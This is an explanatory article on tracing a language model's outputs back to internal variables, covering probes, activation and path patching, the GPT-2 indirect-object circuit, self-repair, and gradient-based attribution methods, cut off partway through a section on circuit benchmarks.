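# Tracing backward from a language model's output to intermediate variables nobody was looking for

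## What counts as finding a variable nobody was looking for?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a score to every possible next piece of text. In between, it computes many quantities that appear in neither the text nor the scores. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model may first arrive at Texas, which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. A *latent variable* is any quantity or concept that a model computes and holds internally, whether or not it shows up in the text. A latent variable on a causal path from the input to a particular output is also an *intermediate variable* for that output.

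Researchers who study the inner workings of models usually look for something they already have in mind. *Backward tracing* starts at an output and follows causal influence back through the network, so in principle it can find variables that nobody thought to look for. Whether it has done so depends a good deal on what counts as finding one.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into *tokens* (words, word fragments and special characters) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Each token position keeps its own vector, which the network's layers modify one after another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this changing vector the *residual stream* and treats it as a communication channel between layers. It has a few hundred dimensions in small models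 and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part. The attention part consists of several heads, which move information between positions. Each head reads from the vectors of the current and earlier tokens and writes a weighted mixture into the current token's vector. One set of weights determines which tokens the head reads from, and a separate set determines what it copies. The MLP part works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get the activations of thousands of *neurons*, applies a simple nonlinear function to each activation, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get a vector of the original size.

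Both parts add their result to the residual stream, so information stays there unless a later component cancels it. After $L$ layers the stream at a given position is a sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's initial vector, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the vectors that the attention and MLP parts of layer $k$ added to the stream. A final matrix turns $h_L$ into one *logit* for each token in the vocabulary, which is the token's score before conversion to a probability. Apart from a rescaling step, the logit for "Austin" is the dot product of $h_L$ with a fixed vector for "Austin", so it splits into one contribution from each component that added to the stream. This split is the first step in tracing backward. The next step is harder because an MLP layer's output depends nonlinearly on its input.

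The simplest possibility is that a concept has its own direction $\phi$ in such a vector, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. The dot product $\phi \cdot h$ then measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the stream shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions, from a strong version, that all of them are. The weak version has plenty of support, but the strong version is false for at least some models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, calls the hypothesis a useful approximation.

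Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several things with no obvious connection, so we can't assume, as early work did, that each concept's direction coincides with a single neuron. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small networks, including one that stores five concepts in two dimensions. It works if each concept is active only rarely, though the overlap causes some interference. Superposition would help large models too, because they have far more neurons than dimensions in the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, as Elhage and colleagues point out, there are a hundred upstream neurons for every dimension available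 to carry their results.

For these reasons, researchers long thought single neurons were poor units of analysis and turned to learned alternatives. But the evidence against neurons was not conclusive. Superposition in large models remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about a hundred neurons are enough to control subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Earlier comparisons had measured the MLP layer's output, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues measured the neurons before that mixing, which cut the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. When they also used a less noisy estimate of each unit's effect, neurons did as well as the learned alternatives.

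### Three ways to look

The standard tool for reading a model's activations is the *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect a concept that the researcher named in advance. To probe for tense, a researcher runs a few thousand sentences through the model, records the activations, labels each sentence as past or present, fits a classifier (usually a linear one), and tests it on new sentences.

A probe can only predict the labels its designer chose. For example, *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves, and tested whether it kept track of the board. Linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty did poorly, but nonlinear probes did well, which suggested that the network stored the board in some complicated form.

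Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tried other labels on the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Their linear probe for *mine*, *yours* and *empty*, relative to the player whose turn it is, reached 99.6% accuracy. The linear probe for black and white had never got above 75%, and guessing each square's most likely colour gives 62%. The network did represent the board linearly, but in a frame of reference nobody had tried. The 75% result didn't indicate which labels would work better, so a person had to think of them. The nonlinear probe didn't help either, because its accuracy of up to 98.7% on the old labels made them look like the right ones.

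*Unsupervised search* does without the labels. It looks for variables in a model's activations without naming a target concept or choosing an output to explain. The most common instrument is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation vector $x$ from a long list $z$ of candidate features, nearly all of which must be zero at any one time. In one common form, training minimises

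$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector and the second term penalises active features. Only afterwards does a person, or another language model, read the texts that activate a feature and propose a name for it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, put the contrast neatly: in probing the concept is an input, and in this kind of search it is an output. They use the distinction to explain why sparse autoencoders lose to simple baselines at detecting concepts one already knows about, yet can still be good at proposing ones that had not occurred to anyone.

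Backward tracing falls between the two. The researcher has to choose an output, such as the logit for "Austin", but need not name any concept. The method returns internal units with estimates of how much each one contributed, and someone still has to work out what they represent. In much recent work, the units come from unsupervised training. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a learned dictionary of 30 million features. If a variable has no feature in that dictionary, the trace cannot show it as a distinct step, however much the model depends on it.

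### Degrees of surprise

"Nobody was looking for it" can mean several things, and published claims differ a lot in which of them they earn.

The least demanding case is an *unexpected value*, where the researcher expected a variable of a certain kind and learns its value from the trace. The Dallas prompt barely qualifies, because anyone would expect a state to come between a city and a state capital, and anyone who knows some American geography can guess which. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know whether the model takes that step or has memorised a shortcut, and they found evidence of both. That is worth knowing, but it confirms a hypothesis and doesn't identify a new variable.

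An *unexpected role* is a stronger result. A familiar concept appears in a place, or does a job, that the researcher had not predicted. When the same group traced the last word of a rhyming couplet, they expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Instead, they found candidate rhyme words already active at the line break before it. The rhyme word itself was no surprise, since it was the output they were tracing. OthelloGPT's board arguably belongs here too, because researchers were looking for the board but were wrong about how the network represented it.

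The most demanding is an *unexpected concept*, one that the researcher could not have written down beforehand. Peng and colleagues point out that an unknown concept may be ordinary once someone sees it. They give the example of a researcher who knows what surprise is but had no idea that it predicts clicks on headlines. There may also be concepts that people have no word for. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description, and observe that most research sticks to the ones that do. This is a problem for every method that ends with a person reading examples and choosing a label. A trace could pass through such a variable, and the researcher might well misname it or discard it as noise.

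Some cases are borderline. Nanda and colleagues also found that OthelloGPT represents which discs the latest move has captured, and they call this encoding unexpected. But they found it with a probe, so somebody must already have had the concept in mind; they were surprised that the network computed it. Surprise also depends on what the researchers believed at the time, and readers have to take their word for that unless they recorded their expectations before running the experiment.

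### Present and used

If a probe reads a concept from a model's activations with 90% accuracy, the information is *present*, meaning that somebody can extract it. This doesn't show that the model *uses* the information, which requires some output to change when the information changes. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the distinction as well established, and describes the residual stream as rich and redundant compared with what the model outputs. Researchers have been less careful about the distinction in practice. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports a common belief that linear probes, at least, identify features the model uses.

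There is good evidence that probes can detect a variable in a model even when the model doesn't need it for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense was useless for the task. Probes could still read tense from the models' sentence vectors about 80% of the time, against 50% for chance, and did no better on models whose training data had mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. When the researchers replaced these with random vectors in a further test, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%.

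That experiment shows that a model can contain information it doesn't need. A more direct test of whether a model uses information is to delete it and measure how the model's predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, an early transformer from Google that predicts words from their context. They fitted a linear probe for a property, projected its direction out of the activations, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the property. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, yet BERT predicted words as accurately after that information was deleted as before (94.2%, compared with 94.0%). Deleting coarse part-of-speech information reduced accuracy from 94% to 62%, whereas deleting the same number of random directions reduced it only to 90%.

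For grammatical dependencies, the method removed 738 directions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage, so the collapse in that case is weak evidence about the role of dependencies. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries only in layers before the point where they intervened.

A probe can find the wrong direction even when the model does use the information. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of 8,000 named people, a quantity that earlier work had shown the model to use. They then replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. With the probe that had the best decoding score, the error was 13.7, the same as with no swap. A probe that decoded less well, because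 its training penalised large weights, reduced the error to 7.1. A direction that they optimised for the swap itself reduced it to 6.4.

The explanation is a short piece of algebra. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the covariance between that direction and the birth year, $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the direction, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ the size of the penalty. With no penalty, a direction along which activations hardly vary gets an enormous weight from the slightest chance correlation. (The decoding scores come from the same prompts that the researchers used to fit the probes, which flatters the unpenalised one.)

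Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a milder version of the same thing in a truthfulness probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the probe's direction into sparse-autoencoder features and compared the features it weighted most with the features that most affected the model's true-or-false answer. The two lists overlapped by about 12%. Deleting features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features on only the probe's list flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the ordering held, but the gap shrank to 12% against 8.5%.

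An exact backward trace finds only variables that affect the chosen logit, so it cannot return information that is present in the model but unused. For example, a trace from the verdict of one of Ravichander's past-tense models should skip any tense information that doesn't affect the verdict, even if a probe can easily read it. In practice, most traces rely on approximations, so a high score suggests that the model uses a variable, but confirming this requires an intervention on the model itself.

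Whether a model uses a piece of information also depends on which part of the output you consider. Information that has no effect on the next word may determine a word two sentences later, and a trace that starts from the next word will not find it.

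## How does swapping activations show what fed an output?

Setting an activation to zero removes all the information it carried. *Activation patching* replaces the activation with its value from a run of the same model on a second, similar prompt, so it changes only the information that differs between the two prompts.

The procedure takes three runs, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates with landmarks. First, the model runs on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. Next, it runs on a contrasting prompt, "The Colosseum is in". Finally, it runs on the contrasting prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation with its saved value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered activation. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris",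 the activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating the last run for every layer and token position shows where that information is.

The usual measure is the *logit difference* (LD), here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Researchers often rescale it so that 0 means no change from the contrasting run and 1 means full recovery:

$$\text{fraction restored} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{contrast}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{contrast}}}$$

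Suppose the difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the contrasting prompt and 2.5 after the patch. The patch has then restored (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 75% of the behaviour.

Probabilities are a worse measure than the logit difference because they respond unevenly to changes in logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. The logit difference also ignores components that raise both cities' logits equally. However, the contrasting run strongly favours "Rome", so a patch that merely damages the model will lower that logit and look like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately is therefore useful.

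### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The patch above restores a behaviour by copying a clean activation into the contrasting run. Researchers also do the reverse, copying an activation from the contrasting run into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Restoring tests whether an activation is sufficient for the behaviour, and breaking tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give quite different lists of components.

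Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". If the contrasting prompt consists of random words, restoring only the head doesn't bring back "Prize", because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Restoring only the neuron does, because its saved value already reflects all its inputs. Restoring one component at a time therefore finds only the neuron, while breaking one at a time finds the neuron, the head and both words.

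If either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, breaking one has no effect because the other still works, but restoring either one when both are broken brings the behaviour back. A failed patch is therefore weak evidence that a component is irrelevant, and a successful patch doesn't show that the component is the only cause.

### Direct and indirect effects

These experiments come from *causal mediation analysis*, a set of statistical methods for separating the ways a treatment affects an outcome. In the standard example, a drug acts on a disease but also causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to gender bias in language models. An edit to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.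 After "The nurse said that", a model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%. The indirect effect through a neuron is how much the output changes when the prompt still says "nurse" but the neuron is given the value it would have had for "man". The direct effect is how much the output changes when the prompt is edited but the neuron keeps its old value. On a related test with ambiguous pronouns, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, had as much effect as intervening on all of them.

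Later work mostly treats the component itself as the cause whose effects are measured. Its *total effect* is the change in the output when a researcher replaces its activation and lets everything downstream respond. Activation patching measures this effect. Its *direct effect* is the change in the output when the researcher replaces its activation but holds every other component at its original value. Its *indirect effect* is the change that reaches the output through other components.

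A three-node network shows how far these can diverge. Let A be a component, B a later component that reads A, and Y the logit difference. A is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrasting prompt. The table shows how much Y changes in two such networks when we copy the contrasting value of A into the clean run.

| Where the new value of A goes | Network 1: B = −¾A, Y = A + B | Network 2: B = ¼A, Y = B |
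|---|---|---|
| Everywhere (total effect) | −1 | −1 |
| Only straight to Y (direct effect) | −4 | 0 |
| Only to B (indirect effect) | +3 | −1 |

Activation patching gives −1 for both networks. But in the first, A is the main source of the answer and B dampens it, while in the second, A matters only because it feeds B.

*Path patching* tells them apart by changing an activation only along a chosen route. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, put the method in a general form. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their result to the stream. There are four routes from input to output, and writing the network out in full allows each route its own copy of the input:

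$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

When all four places hold the same prompt, this is the original network. Putting the contrasting prompt in $x_3$ alone tests whether $f_1$ uses $f_0$'s output.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test a well-known account of *induction heads*, which continue repeated sequences (for example, completing a second "N" with "athan" when "Nathan" appeared earlier). In the simplest version, an earlier head labels each token with the one before it, and the induction head uses those labels to find the token that followed the current one earlier in the text. In a small model with two attention layers, the routes in this account explained only 28% of what the induction heads contributed. Adding routes through other first-layer heads raised the figure to 49%. The score is strict because it counts errors on every token rather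 than letting them cancel. Still, the result shows that an account can include plausible heads and omit much of their input.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known backward trace of this kind is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced path patching to explain a single behaviour of GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 sentences of this type, it gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The contrasting sentences used for patching had three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice.

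The researchers started at the logits. They replaced each head's output in turn, only on its direct route to the logits, and found three heads that pushed the output strongly towards the right name. They then looked for heads that fed those three, and so on back towards the input. At each step they also had to work out what the new heads did, mostly from which tokens those heads attended to. The resulting *circuit*, a part of the network that accounts for most of a behaviour, has 26 heads in seven classes.

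| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same thing by another mechanism |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Supply the induction heads with the preceding token |
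| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Raise "Mary" mainly when the name movers are missing |

The first three classes match the steps a person might write down: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues had not anticipated some of the other classes. The negative name movers reliably push the model away from the right answer, and the researchers could only speculate that this limits the penalty for confident mistakes. The induction heads were familiar from other work, but here they passed on a position instead of predicting the next token.

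The S-inhibition heads turned out to carry two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the position where it first occurred. The position signal is the closest thing in the study to an unexpected intermediate variable. The name movers use it to avoid attending to that position, and it has more than twice the effect of the name signal.

The circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference when every other head's output is replaced by an average over the three-name sentences. A harder test of completeness removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. They behaved similarly when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, almost the size of the original effect. The full model was therefore using something that the circuit lacks.

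A test for sufficiency may pick out far fewer heads. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports that the smallest sufficient set in GPT-2 small is three of the four S-inhibition heads. It counts a score of 0.9 as sufficient, and no single head scores above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466. Testing heads one at a time would therefore make each of them look nearly irrelevant.

### Backup heads and self-repair

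Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the trace on the damaged model, they found that other heads were now supplying the name. This is a serious problem for any method that judges a component by the effect of removing it.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this compensation, because dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might reward spare capacity. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled this out as a general explanation in *The Hydra Effect*, where they found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP layers that had been suppressing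 the most likely token suppressed it less. In the middle layers, these responses together made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text in several model families. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. The repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution. Perhaps 30% of it came from the rescaling step before the logits, because removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream and the rescaling then magnifies what is left.

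"Repair" may be the wrong word. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), heads already oppose each other in the undamaged model. The seven indirect-object heads that fit its account are all counterweights, meaning they offset part of what other heads write. Network 1 in the earlier table behaves like this. Removing A directly lowers the output by 4, but the total drop is only 1. The difference of 3 comes from B no longer cancelling part of A's contribution, although it looks like repair. This account may not cover every backup head, but it fits the negative name movers well, since their opposition weakens once the name movers are removed.

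Whatever the mechanism, removing one head at a time doesn't reveal these backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each one, and the eight backups came near the bottom. When it ranked heads by how much their importance grew after removing the name movers, the backups came near the top. The ranking's accuracy at picking out backups rose from 0.60 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this method requires knowing which heads to remove first.

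Redundancy also appears in models other than GPT-2 small. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examined the same task in six models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In five of them, deleting the relevant part of the activations at only the repeated name or only the final token left much of the ability intact, while deleting it at both reduced performance to about chance.

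### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes many patches. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. The algorithm treats the model as a graph whose edges are the connections between components, and works from the output back to the input. At each component, it tests the incoming edges one at a time, replacing the value each edge carries with the value from a contrasting prompt. If the model's predictions shift by less than a chosen threshold, it deletes the edge permanently. Otherwise it keeps the edge and later examines the component at the other end in the same way.

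ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model completes with a later year. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the graph included all five types of component in their circuit. This is good evidence that the algorithm can reproduce work done by hand. Conmy and colleagues offer a graph for gendered pronouns as evidence that it can also discover something new. That graph ran through token positions that nobody had expected to matter.

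The results depend heavily on the settings. On two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, ACDC did badly when it swapped in activations from a contrasting input, but it recovered both circuits perfectly when it used zeros instead. On the indirect-object task, it missed the negative name movers when it scored edges by logit difference, because these heads lower that score and removing them doesn't reduce it. ACDC also has to run the model again for every edge it tests, so later methods estimate the effects from gradients.

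### What the contrasting prompt decides

Patching locates components but doesn't show what they compute, a question Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explicitly leave aside. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that treated the two as separate problems, with one track for finding a circuit and another for matching components to variables in a causal model.

More fundamentally, a patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that process the leader's identity, but not those that register that the answer should be a country, since both prompts call for one. In the earlier example about the capital of the state containing Dallas, replacing "Dallas" with "Houston" would show nothing about Texas, since the state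 and the answer stay the same. Replacing it with "Oakland" changes the city, state and capital together, so a successful patch wouldn't reveal which of the three the activation carried.

The results also depend on how the contrast is made. Zhang and Nanda looked for the indirect-object heads by patching whole head outputs, using either a swapped name or random noise added to the name's vector. The two methods picked out different heads, and neither found more than one of the three name movers, whether the results were scored by probability or by logit difference. In a larger GPT-2 model, adding noise had made factual recall appear concentrated in MLP layers around layer 16, but that peak largely disappeared when they swapped in another landmark instead. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never normally enters.

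Wang and colleagues used several contrasts to separate the two signals in the S-inhibition heads. They built six sets of sentences in which the repeated name, its position, or both differed from the original, then patched the heads' outputs from each set into the original sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45 when they randomised the names but kept the position, and to −0.99 when they kept the repeated name but reversed the positions. With a single contrast that changed both, they could have found the same four heads without learning that position mattered. They already suspected a position signal when they built the contrasts that revealed it.

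## When can gradients stand in for swapping?

Activation patching takes one run of the model for every component it tests, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of components grows. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with about 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Neel Nanda proposed *attribution patching*, which estimates the effects of all those patches from three passes through the network.

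### One backward pass for every component

Let $a$ be a component's activation on the clean prompt and $a'$ its activation on the contrasting prompt. Let $M(a)$ be the metric, such as the logit difference, as a function of that one activation, with later layers responding as usual. The true effect of the patch is $M(a') - M(a)$. Attribution patching replaces the curve $M$ with a straight line that has the same slope at $a$:

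$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a M(a)$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ measures how fast the metric $M$ changes as each number in the activation $a$ changes slightly. If one of those numbers falls by 0.5 and its gradient is 2, the estimated effect on the metric is −1.

Two forward passes, one on each prompt, record $a$ and $a'$ for every component. A single backward pass through the clean run then computes the gradient for every component, starting at the metric and using the chain rule to get each layer's gradient from that of the layer above. Since the chain rule adds up all the routes from a component to the output, the score estimates the component's total effect.

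The method also works for the connections, or edges, between components. An edge's score is the change in the upstream component's output multiplied by the gradient at the downstream component's input. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) used this to score every edge in a model from the same three passes. The reduction in compute compared with ACDC grows with the size of the model. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, while the larger models in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) have about a million.

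### Where the straight line fails

Suppose the output is $\min(a, 1)$, with $a = 3$ on the clean prompt and $a' = 0$ on the contrasting one. Replacing $a$ with $a'$ changes the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the function is flat at $a = 3$, so the gradient there is 0 and attribution patching gives an estimate of $(0 - 3) \times 0 = 0$, even though $a$ fully determines the output. If we instead restore $a$ from 0 to 3, the gradient at the starting point is 1, so the estimate is 3, although the true effect is 1.

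*Integrated gradients* avoid this by averaging the gradient along the path from $a$ to $a'$:

$$M(a') - M(a) = (a' - a) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_a M\big(a + t(a' - a)\big)\, dt$$

In the example, the slope is 0 for the first two thirds of the path and 1 for the last third. The average slope is 1/3, which gives the right answer, $-3 \times 1/3 = -1$. In practice, researchers average over a few points, which introduces some error. Using the slopes at the midpoints of five equal steps gives −1.2, and using ten steps gives −0.9.

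The equation is exact only if the path moves one component at a time, which again requires separate computation for each component. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) estimates that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task for the attention heads of a model with 8 billion parameters. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions that need less computation. One moves the input embeddings of the whole prompt in five steps and uses the averaged gradients for every component at once. The other moves the activations one layer at a time, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers. Researchers call the versions for edges EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations (EAP stands for edge attribution patching).

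### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Attention heads often behave like the flat part of $\min(a, 1)$. A head scores each token it could read by comparing a *query* vector from the current token with a *key* vector from that token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.999, and a patched key lowers that token's score by 10. The weight falls to about 0.04, but the gradient predicts that it will fall only to about 0.99.

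Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax exactly with the swapped query or key. It then multiplies the change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights, so it treats only the rest of the network as linear. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

AtP\* also deals with effects that nearly cancel. In Network 1 in the previous section, A had a direct effect of −4 and an indirect effect of +3 through B. If B responded nonlinearly and the gradient overestimated the indirect effect by a third, the two estimates would add up to 0 and A would seem irrelevant. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. With B's layer blocked, the estimate for A is −4, so the average is above 0.

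To test these repairs, Kramár and colleagues ranked components by estimated effect, actually patched them in that order, and counted the forward passes needed to find those with the largest true effects. On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching random groups of components, and AtP\* did better still. On a prompt asking which country a city is in, the softmax repair accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. The repair for cancellation found a few important neurons that attribution patching had missed, but it helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because different effects cancel on different prompts.

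This test measures how well a method ranks components, not whether its estimates are the right size. It also tolerates false positives, since actually patching those components exposes them. A missed component is worse because nobody goes on to patch it. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random subsets of the low-ranked components to put a statistical bound on the size of any missed effect.

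### Changing the rules of the backward pass

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the three passes but replaces the gradient with coefficients from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The method's rules treat parts of the network as constants during the backward pass, including the attention weights, the scaling factor in normalisation layers and the ratio of each neuron's output to its input. Where the network multiplies two signals, each gets half the credit.

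In the $\min(a, 1)$ example, the ratio of output to input at $a = 3$ is 1/3. Treating this ratio as a constant gives $-3 \times 1/3 = -1$, which is correct and needs no averaging. But if the contrasting value were 2, the output would stay at 1. The plain gradient would correctly give 0, while the rule would give −1/3. The rules work well when they suit the change being made, and someone has to choose them for each architecture.

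Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with real patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's advantage was smaller for attention outputs. MLP outputs are large units, and Kramár and colleagues had warned that gradients might be less reliable for whole layers than for single neurons or heads.

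### How accurate are the estimates?

Zhang and Wang measured the error directly. They averaged it over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the result as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients (10 steps) | Second-order correction (5 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
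| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | too expensive | 48.7% |

The second-order correction is their own. It adds a term for how the slope changes along the patch:

$$\text{effect} \approx \delta \cdot \nabla_a M + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. A single step would not help with $\min(a, 1)$, because its curvature at $a = 3$ is also zero. On one task with large patches, a single step overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the patch into five steps reduced the error to 18%.

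Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the component, not from the component's own nonlinearity. The curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This suggests that correcting only the nearest nonlinearity, as AtP\* does for attention, will often not be enough, though they did not run AtP\* or RelP in this comparison. The results for factual recall are puzzling. Integrated gradients become exact as the number of steps grows, but too few steps may not fully explain the remaining error, because two different methods stopped at almost the same error.

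Another approach is to actually patch a few components and use the errors in their estimates to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt many of the errors have the same sign. They patched a small sample of neurons, shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error, and used the rest of their computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B this reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time only to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction matters more for measuring effects than for making a shortlist. Corrections carried over from earlier prompts are riskier. They reduced the error in average effects by at least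 75% on factual recall, but on the indirect-object task they increased it by 52% in one of the two models tested.

### Which method finds the best circuit?

A method can estimate individual effects well and still choose a poor set of components. MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, tests the set as a whole. It leaves a circuit's edges intact, replaces the values of all other edges with those from a contrasting prompt, and measures what fraction of the model's logit difference remains. It repeats this for circuits of many sizes. *Circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the average gap between that fraction and 1, so lower is better. *Circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the average of the fraction itself, and higher counts as better.

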